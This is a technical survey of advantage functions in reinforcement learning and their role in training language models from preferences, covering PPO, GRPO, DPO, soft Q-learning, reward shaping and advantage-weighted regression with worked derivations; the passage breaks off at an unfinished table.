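# Advantage functions as reward signals in preference training of language models

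## Rewards, values and advantages for a model that writes one token at a time

An advantage function measures how much better or worse a choice is than the average choice at the same point. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Researchers have applied it to language models since about 2019. Much of that work starts from preference judgments, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

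Such a verdict covers a whole response, although the model made hundreds or thousands of choices in writing it, most of which had little effect on the outcome. An advantage estimate is attractive as a training signal because it can apply to a single choice. However, advantages can't be observed directly. Some methods estimate them by sampling more text, others train a separate network to predict them, and a growing number calculate them from the probabilities of another language model. That model may be a reference model, which training starts from or stays close to, or a teacher, which provides the signal for training a student.

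### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until an end token is drawn. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard description of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi$, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, is the language model itself. The transition only appends the chosen token, so the choice of token is the only source of randomness. The reward is zero until the response $y$ ends, when a learned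 reward model or a verifier (a program that checks the final answer) assigns it a score $R(x,y)$.

Because the transition is trivial, a language model can resume from any prefix as often as one likes by reading it again, whereas a robot cannot return to the middle of a stride. The late reward becomes a bigger problem as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which tokens or steps caused a good or bad outcome), puts a response to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's average response to a hard competition problem at about 23,000. Agents that call tools often run past 100,000 tokens, and for them the transition is also no longer trivial, because web pages and program outputs enter the prefix alongside the model's own words.

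The return from any point is the sum of the rewards that come after it; here that is just $R(x,y)$, wherever in the response one stands. Three expectations follow, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define for decision problems in general:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

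The value $V$ of a prefix is the reward expected from there onwards if the model keeps sampling tokens from its policy. The Q-function is the same expectation with the next token fixed, and the advantage of that token is $Q - V$. All three depend on the policy, so a prefix with a low value for a weak model may have a high value for a strong one. The advantages of the possible next tokens at any prefix, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, average to zero.

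If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the probability of success. Because a token only extends the prefix, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ at every step before the last. The advantage of a token is therefore how much it changes the probability of success.

Subtracting $V$ matters because $Q$ depends partly on how easy the problem is. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On the hard problem it opens with a good idea, which raises its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.30. On the easy problem it opens with a blunder, which lowers its chance from 0.90 to 0.70. The blunder has the higher $Q$, 0.70 against 0.30, only because its problem is easier. Subtracting $V$ gives +0.20 for the good idea and −0.20 for the blunder. Finished responses are scored the same way. A correct answer gets +0.1 on the easy problem and +0.9 on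 the hard one, while a wrong answer gets −0.9 on the easy problem and −0.1 on the hard one.

The token advantages along a response sum to $R(x,y) - V(x)$, the advantage of the whole response, because each is a difference between successive values and the intermediate values cancel. This sum doesn't determine how the total is divided among the tokens, and in real reasoning text the division is very uneven. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated success probabilities along solutions to competition problems and found that most steps changed them little or not at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give examples of steps that change them a lot. In one, a solution correctly derives $\sin^2 x = 0$, and the estimated chance of success then falls by 0.992 with the claim that the only solution is $x = 0$. In another, a correct counting step raises it by 0.430.

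### Training with an advantage as the weight

Policy gradient methods adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$. With advantages as weights, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes the sampled token likelier. A positive advantage moves the model that way, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and the magnitude sets how far. One could use the raw return as the weight instead and get the same gradient on average. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the reason: for any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the chosen token,

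$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. What the baseline changes is the noise. With finite samples, a raw reward of 1 reinforces everything in a correct response, including the luck of having drawn an easy prompt. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues state that the advantage yields almost the lowest possible variance of any such weight, provided one knows it.

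The exact value of a prefix is unknown, and the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each prefix. PPO computes advantages from those predictions and limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and samples a group of responses to the same prompt. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is that response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is correct, its tokens each receive about +1.73 and the tokens of the other three about −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage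 is zero and the group provides no signal.

PPO's baseline varies from prefix to prefix, which is meant to give finer-grained credit, but its critic mostly cannot tell a good step from a bad one. In the usual setting for language models, PPO's advantage estimate reduces to $R(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction. Wang and colleagues compared the changes that PPO critics predicted between points in a response with changes estimated by sampling many continuations. The critics got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is no better than chance. At the false claim about $x = 0$, the critic predicted a slight improvement. PPO can still learn with a poor critic because, as the 2015 paper on advantage estimation shows, an estimate of the form $R - \hat V$ gives the right gradient on average however bad $\hat V$ is. But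 a poor critic makes the gradient noisier and fails to provide the fine-grained credit that was the reason for having one.

Better estimates seem to improve results. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with fresh samples. At each reasoning step, they had the model generate several continuations of the prefix and averaged their rewards. Their method beat PPO and GRPO on two mathematics datasets and reached the baselines' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Wang and colleagues kept a critic but built its prediction as a running sum over tokens, which improved mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two base models. Oddly, their critic got the direction of change right only 52.71% of the time in a controlled comparison. Small gains in credit assignment may compound over a training run, or the test may be too harsh, since the sign of a change hardly matters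 when the true change is near zero.

### Learning from comparisons

A verifier works only where answers are right or wrong, so for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or a summary, the reward has to come from people's judgements. Lambert describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The preference data are triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

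To turn choices into numbers, practitioners usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers one response depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 1 means the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means it wins about 95% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions, so preferences fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. That constant includes the difficulty of the prompt, which an advantage subtracts anyway, and the difference in reward between two responses to one prompt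 equals the difference in their whole-response advantages.

Optimising the fitted reward without restraint would drive the model towards strange text on which the reward model is wrong. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

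Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

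The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues saw that nobody needs to. Solving for the reward gives

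$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and because the last term depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. (It is the soft value of the prompt, the counterpart of $V$ under a KL penalty, which already hints that the log-ratio is a kind of advantage.) What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

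$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the data. Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives to a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The quantity $\beta \log \rho(y)$, the log-ratio of the trained model to its reference scaled by $\beta$, is the implicit reward. A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most force on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round. At the start the two models are identical, every implicit reward is zero, and each pair carries a weight of one half. Once the trained model separates a pair by an implicit reward of 3, the weight is below 0.05 and the pair has almost ceased to matter.

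### What a binary label leaves out

A label of this kind does not record the size of the preference. A judge who finds one answer marginally clearer and a judge who finds the other answer dangerous each produce a single tick. The Bradley-Terry model infers size from how often judges prefer one answer to the other, so it needs many judgements of the same or similar pairs, but most pairs get only one. For a pair with one label, considered alone, the loss keeps falling however large the reward gap becomes. Only the need to fit other pairs with the same parameters, or an early end to training, limits the gap. Lambert covers variants of the reward-model loss that add a margin for the strength of a preference, but these require collecting data on that strength.

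The preference model also can't represent ties. It allows only two outcomes, whose probabilities sum to one, so a judge who sees no difference must choose at random or discard the pair, even though "equally good" is information about the rewards. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) is one attempt to use this information.

For token-level training, the most serious limitation of a preference label is that it doesn't show where in a response the difference in quality lies. Two responses may share a sound first half and then differ in one sentence, but the label doesn't identify that sentence. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the Bradley-Terry model for token sequences so that it depends only on the sum of the token rewards in each response. If the rewards in a three-step response sum to 2, then 2, 0, 0 fits the label exactly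 as well as 0, 0, 2 or 5, −5, 2. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness when the label is a verifier's judgment of the whole response. Local credit is only weakly identified, and a model can fit the outcomes by rewarding formatting that happens to accompany success.

One can pay for labels on every step and use them to train a process reward model, which scores each step, not just the ending. But Lambert points out that these labels tend to mark whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path, so they are not advantages. For example, restating the problem accurately is a correct step, but its advantage is about zero.

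### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Distillation gets a denser signal from a teacher model, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each prefix. The student learns to match all of these probabilities. Ordinary training on text shows only which token came next, while the teacher's distribution also shows which other tokens would have done nearly as well and which would have been absurd.

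Matching a student $q$ to a teacher $p$ requires a measure of mismatch, usually the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The forward direction $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse direction $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ weights each discrepancy by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not.

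The forward and reverse divergences can rank two students differently. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student puts a third on each token, and another puts 0.98 on the first and 0.01 on each of the others. The forward divergence is lower for the even student, at 0.32 against 1.58, but the reverse divergence is slightly lower for the concentrated one, at 0.63 against 0.68. A student too small to copy its teacher fully will therefore tend to imitate everything the teacher does, but imprecisely, when trained on the forward divergence, and to imitate only part of it, but well, when trained on the reverse.

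The KL penalty in the preference objective is a reverse KL, with the trained policy first and the reference model in the teacher's place. The order varies in this literature, and the trust-region method that preceded PPO puts the old policy first. The reverse direction is convenient to estimate because it is an average over tokens the student would choose, so one can sample a token from the student and compare the log-probabilities that the teacher and student give it. In on-policy distillation, where the student trains on text it wrote, that comparison works much like a reward for each token. Whose text supplies the prefixes is decided separately from the direction of the divergence, though the two often go together.

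### One number per response, per token or per vocabulary entry

An advantage can attach to a whole response, to each token the model sampled, or to every token it could have sampled.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) observes that this amounts to treating the full response as a single action. The original derivation of DPO also treats it that way. This approach takes little compute, and enough samples will reveal the useful tokens, because they appear more often in good responses than in bad ones. It becomes imprecise in long texts. In Zhang's example, an agent's one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

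PPO assigns a separate advantage to each sampled token. The continuation-sampling method of Kazemnejad and colleagues is slightly coarser: it gives all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage, because sampling new continuations at every token would take too much compute.

Computing an advantage for every entry in the vocabulary also covers tokens the model did not write. Suppose the model wrote "therefore" where "however" would have made the argument work. A sampled-token method can only lower the probability of "therefore", and it gets no information about "however" until the model samples it. A vocabulary-wide signal can raise the probability of "however" immediately. Sampling continuations for tens of thousands of candidates at each position is impractical, but a language model produces a probability for all of them in a single pass, so a signal built from these probabilities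 takes little extra computation. Gao and colleagues train a model in this form to estimate prefix values, then apply the resulting advantages to the likelier candidate tokens as well as to the sampled one. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 16.3% to 16.7%, a small gain. Gains were limited with less reliable reward models, and Gao and colleagues warn that where the local scores are wrong, updating many candidates promotes plausible but incorrect tokens that the model never wrote.

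## Advantage weighting and soft Q-functions before language models, 1993 to 2020

Language-model training uses advantages in two forms, as weights on training examples and as log-ratios between the probabilities of two models. Researchers developed both on robots, simulated bodies and video games. Both follow from the same optimisation problem, reward maximisation with a KL penalty, although the earliest work on advantages did not include the penalty.

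### Why anyone subtracts a value from Q

*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993), a US Air Force technical report, starts from a weakness of Q-learning, which estimates Q from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. If a controller acts many times a second, one bad action followed by good ones barely reduces the total reward. The Q-values of the actions in any one state are then nearly equal, while those of different states differ widely. A neural network with a small fitting error can capture the large differences between states but miss the tiny differences between actions, which are the only ones that determine what to do.

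In Baird's test problem, the controller sets the velocity $u$ of a point at position $x$, and reward accrues at the rate $-x^2-u^2$. For a short time step $\Delta t$ and no discounting, the best Q-function is roughly

$$Q^*(x,u) \approx -x^2 - \Delta t\,(x+u)^2.$$

The action appears only in the second term, which shrinks to nothing with the time step. Baird subtracted the Q-value of the best action and divided by the time step:

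$$A^*(x,u) = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\Big[Q^*(x,u) - \max_{u'} Q^*(x,u')\Big] \approx -(x+u)^2.$$

This advantage function keeps its shape however short the time step. In simulations with long steps and no noise, learning advantages was slightly faster than learning Q. With noise or short steps, it was more than 100,000 times faster. The test problem was simple, and the approximating functions had the right form for it, but the difficulty with learning Q is general and also arises with long responses from language models.

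Baird's advantage is $Q - V$ per unit of time, with $V$ taken from the optimal policy. Because that policy always chooses the best action, the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Learning it required learning $V$ as well. Two years later, Dayan and Singh noted that advantages should be easier for a network to represent than values, but that they don't appear to satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its neighbours. A cruder scheme stores values and changes in value, and updates each from the other. Baird gave an eight-state example in which this scheme cycles forever and ranks the worst policy as the best.

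### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

An advantage can also serve as the reward itself, provided that the substitution doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a reward can change this. Klassen's 2016 slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

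Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't do this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $F = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. (With discounting, the discount factor multiplies $\Phi(s')$.) A cyclist who returns to the same spot then gains nothing overall. For the proof, take the Bellman equation of the original problem, here without chance in the transitions,

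$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \big[r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \max_{a'}\big[Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the modified reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ as its solution. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The value of the state falls by that amount too, and the advantages don't change at all. (Without discounting, the potential must be zero where the episode ends.)

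Klassen points out that setting $\Phi = V^*$ would make every optimal value in the new problem zero, which makes learning easy. The modified reward is then $r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage of the action. Using this advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged and removes the need to look ahead, since the best action has the highest immediate reward. If the potential is only a rough estimate of $V^*$, learning may be slower, but the best policy still doesn't change. Adding $V^*(s')$ without subtracting $V^*(s)$ does not guarantee this. A language model could then collect reward by writing more tokens from a promising prefix, as the cyclist did by riding in circles.

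*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any change other than rescaling the reward or adding a potential difference can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this for additive bonuses, which must still be potential differences even if they have to preserve optimal policies only for a much smaller set of possible transitions. For a single known task, more changes preserve the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them. Text generation has known transitions, so a token-level reward of some other form isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs a separate justification.

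### The optimum under a KL penalty

The preference objective penalizes the KL divergence over the whole response. This divergence equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, so one can instead apply a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))$ at every prefix. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) give the derivation in this form in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* and say that the formulation is older.

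Start with the last token, where $Q(s,a)$ is simply the final reward. The task is to choose a distribution $\pi$ over tokens that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Define a value and a candidate policy:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

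The definition of $V$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. Taking logs of the expression for $\pi^*$ gives $Q = V + \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Substitute this into the objective, and the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi\,Q - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = V(s) + \beta\sum_a \pi\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \beta\sum_a \pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = V(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

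Since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is $V(s)$, and only $\pi^*$ attains it.

One token earlier, the best total available after choosing $a$ is the immediate reward plus the value just found, so

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'),$$

and the same argument applies again, back to the prompt. These are the soft value and the soft Q-function, and $A = Q - V$ is the soft advantage. Soft Q leaves out the penalty for the current token but includes the penalties for all later ones.

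To see how $\beta$ works, suppose the reference model gives probability 0.8 to a final token with reward 0 and 0.2 to one with reward 1. At $\beta = 1$, the soft value is 0.30 and the optimal policy raises the better token's probability to 0.40. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft value is 0.84 and the better token's probability exceeds 0.999. $V$ falls towards 0.2, the average reward under the reference model, as $\beta$ grows, and rises towards the reward of the best token as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q-learning* (2017) recovers ordinary Q-learning in the limit of zero $\beta$. In the same limit, the soft advantage becomes Baird's, apart from the division by the time step.

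Potential-based shaping still leaves the soft advantage and the optimal policy unchanged under the penalty, because adding $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward lowers both $Q$ and $V$ at a prefix $s$ by $\Phi(s)$.

### Solved for the policy: weighted regression

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the probability of every action, but a neural network still has to learn it. A natural way is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, in which only the term $-\sum_a \pi^*\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Replacing $\pi^*$ by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}$ turns this into

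$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big].$$

This is ordinary supervised learning on weighted samples from the reference model. In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, weights of 2.02 on the better token and 0.74 on the other move their probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.40 and 0.60.

Before this derivation, Peters and Schaal (2007) had used the method in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* to teach robot arms to follow a path with the hand. They repeatedly weighted the motor commands tried so far by an exponential function of their reward, then fitted a new policy to the weighted commands. A simulated three-joint arm learned nearly the same commands as the analytical solution after about two hours of real-time training. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and matched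 the solution less closely. Rewards were immediate, and the weights used the reward with no value subtracted.

In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) subtracted a value estimate $V$ from the return $R$. They sought the policy that most improves on the policy $\mu$ that collected the data, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the two. The solution has the form above, with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their algorithm (AWR) keeps recent experience in a buffer and alternates between regressing $V$ on states to predict returns and fitting the policy by regression with weights $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$.

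Subtracting $V$ matters because real networks can't fit every state perfectly and must compromise between them. With raw returns in the exponent, they would mostly fit the states where returns are high. A policy that could fit every state perfectly wouldn't be affected, because subtracting $V$ multiplies all the weights in a state by the same factor. When Peng and colleagues removed this baseline, performance dropped noticeably. On a simulated running task, AWR scored 9,136, against 1,400 for reward-weighted regression and 4,920 for PPO, though the baseline doesn't explain the whole gap because reusing old data also helped. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, AWR scored 4,996, against 8,048 for soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time.

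Weighted regression never needs to evaluate an action outside the data. This made it attractive for language models, whose builders often have a fixed set of responses. Trained on a million recorded time steps, with no further interaction with the environment, AWR matched or beat the policies that produced the data.

When $\beta$ is small, the exponential weighting can let one sample with a large advantage dominate a batch. Peng and colleagues capped the weights, which keeps training stable but means the regression target is no longer exactly $\pi^*$. Because every weight is positive, a bad action loses probability only when better ones gain it, so if the data contain no good actions in some state, the model learns to imitate bad ones.

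### Solved for the advantage: log-ratios along any path

Taking logs of the same formula gives

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference can therefore read off the soft advantage of every action, without a critic or further sampling. Replacing $Q$ by $r + V(s')$ gives an equation between neighbouring states,

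$$V(s) - V(s') = r(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

and adding it up along a sequence of actions cancels the intermediate values:

$$V(s_1) - V(s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big].$$

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) called this path consistency in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. It holds for any sequence, including one that no sensible policy would produce. In ordinary Q-learning, rewards collected after a bad action don't directly measure the optimal value, so multi-step updates on old data aren't theoretically sound. In path consistency, the log-probabilities correct for each action's quality.

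The converse also holds, which makes the equation usable for training. Suppose some $\pi$ and $V$ satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action. Then $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}$, and since its probabilities sum to one, $V(s)$ must be the soft value computed from $V(s')$. $V$ is zero at the end of a response, so by backward induction $V$ is the soft value everywhere and $\pi$ is the optimal policy. Weighted regression and path consistency therefore have the same target if the regression uses the soft advantage and the network can represent the optimal policy.

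Nachum and colleagues trained a policy and a value function to minimise the squared violation of the multi-step equation, using both fresh and stored sequences. On tasks such as copying symbols and adding ternary numbers, their method performed about as well as a standard actor-critic baseline in the easier cases and clearly better in the harder ones. Seeding the buffer with only ten expert sequences helped considerably. In a variant, they derived both the policy and the value function from the Q-values of a single network. This variant did slightly worse on simple tasks and as well or better on difficult ones. Researchers applied the idea that a policy can serve as its own critic to DPO-trained language models in 2024.

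Their version used an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, instead of a KL penalty. A follow-up method, Trust-PCL, extended the result to the KL form, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the reference is uniform, the two objectives differ only by a constant of $\beta\log n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of actions. Schulman and colleagues found that this constant made a big difference on Atari games, because a positive constant at each step rewards longer episodes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would be $11.5\beta$ per token, which would reward the model for writing more.

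### Soft Q-learning is a policy gradient

The log-ratio identity also connects policy gradient methods and Q-learning, which had seemed quite different. Schulman and colleagues showed that with a KL penalty, the two make the same update on average.

Take a single choice with reward $r$. Let a network output $Q_\theta$, and let $V_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta$ be the soft value and policy that it implies, so that $Q_\theta(a) = V_\theta + \beta\log(\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a))$. Sample actions from $\pi_\theta$ and fit $Q_\theta$ by least squares. The gradient of $\tfrac12(Q_\theta(a)-r)^2$ is $(Q_\theta(a)-r)\,\nabla Q_\theta(a)$, and $\nabla Q_\theta$ is the sum of $\nabla V_\theta$ and $\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Averaging over actions, with the rule that a baseline contributes nothing to $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, leaves

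$$-\beta\,\nabla J_\theta + (V_\theta - J_\theta)\,\nabla V_\theta, \qquad J_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A gradient descent step on the first term is a policy gradient step on the penalised reward. The second term fits $V_\theta$ to the penalised reward the policy currently earns. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that this second term is needed because a policy determines its Q-function only up to a constant in each state. Schulman and colleagues extend the calculation to sequences of choices.

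The equivalence holds only when the actions come from the current policy, and only between average gradients, so individual updates differ in their noise. The equivalence also sets the weight of the value error relative to the policy term at $1/\beta$. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.01, that weight is 100, whereas practitioners used about 0.5, and training at 100 was unstable. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to the usual balance, their Q-learning method's learning curves on Atari closely matched those of the actor-critic method.

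### Whose future the advantage assumes

The $A$ in both views is algebraically the same, but the algorithms in use often have different advantages. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains that the advantage in AWR is that of taking one action and then following the sampling policy. A log-ratio against $\pi^*$ gives the advantage of taking the action and then continuing optimally, net of the penalty.

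The sampling policy's Q-values and the soft Q-values can rank actions differently. Suppose a reference model finds two opening tokens equally likely. After the safe one, its responses always earn 0.5. After the ambitious one, they earn 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. With the reference model as sampling policy, the Q-values are 0.5 for the safe opening and 0.3 for the ambitious one. The soft Q-values at $\beta = 0.1$ are 0.50 and 0.88, because the optimal policy would make the responses that earn 1 more likely after the ambitious opening. Regression on the sampling policy's advantages therefore cuts the probability of the ambitious opening to 0.12, while the KL-penalised optimum raises it to 0.98. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, the soft Q-values are 0.50 and 0.42, so both kinds of Q-value favour the safe opening.

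Further rounds would narrow this gap, because the same regression also trains the model to finish the ambitious opening well, and fresh samples would then give that opening a higher value. But each round measures its penalty from newer data, so the policy can drift far from where it started. Measuring the penalty from a fixed reference model limits this drift.

How one computes the weights matters as well. When the only reward comes at the end, unrolling the recursion for $V$ gives

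$$V(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

Exponentiating each sample's return individually makes an action's average weight reproduce the soft optimum, so the ambitious opening gets its 0.98. Averaging the returns first, for instance with a critic, makes the weight reflect how the sampling policy would continue. Peng and colleagues used estimates that rely partly on a critic because raw returns were noisier and worked somewhat worse. Outside pure text generation, exponentiating raw returns also has the drawback of treating chance outcomes, such as a web search that happens to succeed, as if the policy could choose them.

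Reading an advantage from a log-ratio has a different weakness. The formula requires the optimal policy, but all anyone has is a model that training has moved some distance from its reference. For any trained $\pi$, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is still a valid soft advantage if the reward is defined as that same log-ratio term, since path consistency then holds with $V = 0$ throughout. Whether that reward resembles the intended one is an empirical question.

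### Better than which average?

An ordinary advantage averages to zero under its own policy because $V$ is by definition the average of $Q$. The soft value is not. Averaging the log-ratio identity over the optimal policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[A(s,a)] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

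which is positive wherever the two models differ. Averaged over the reference model instead, the soft advantage is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is negative. For the two-token example at $\beta = 1$, the versions compare as follows.

| Kind of advantage | Token with reward 0 | Token with reward 1 | Average under its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
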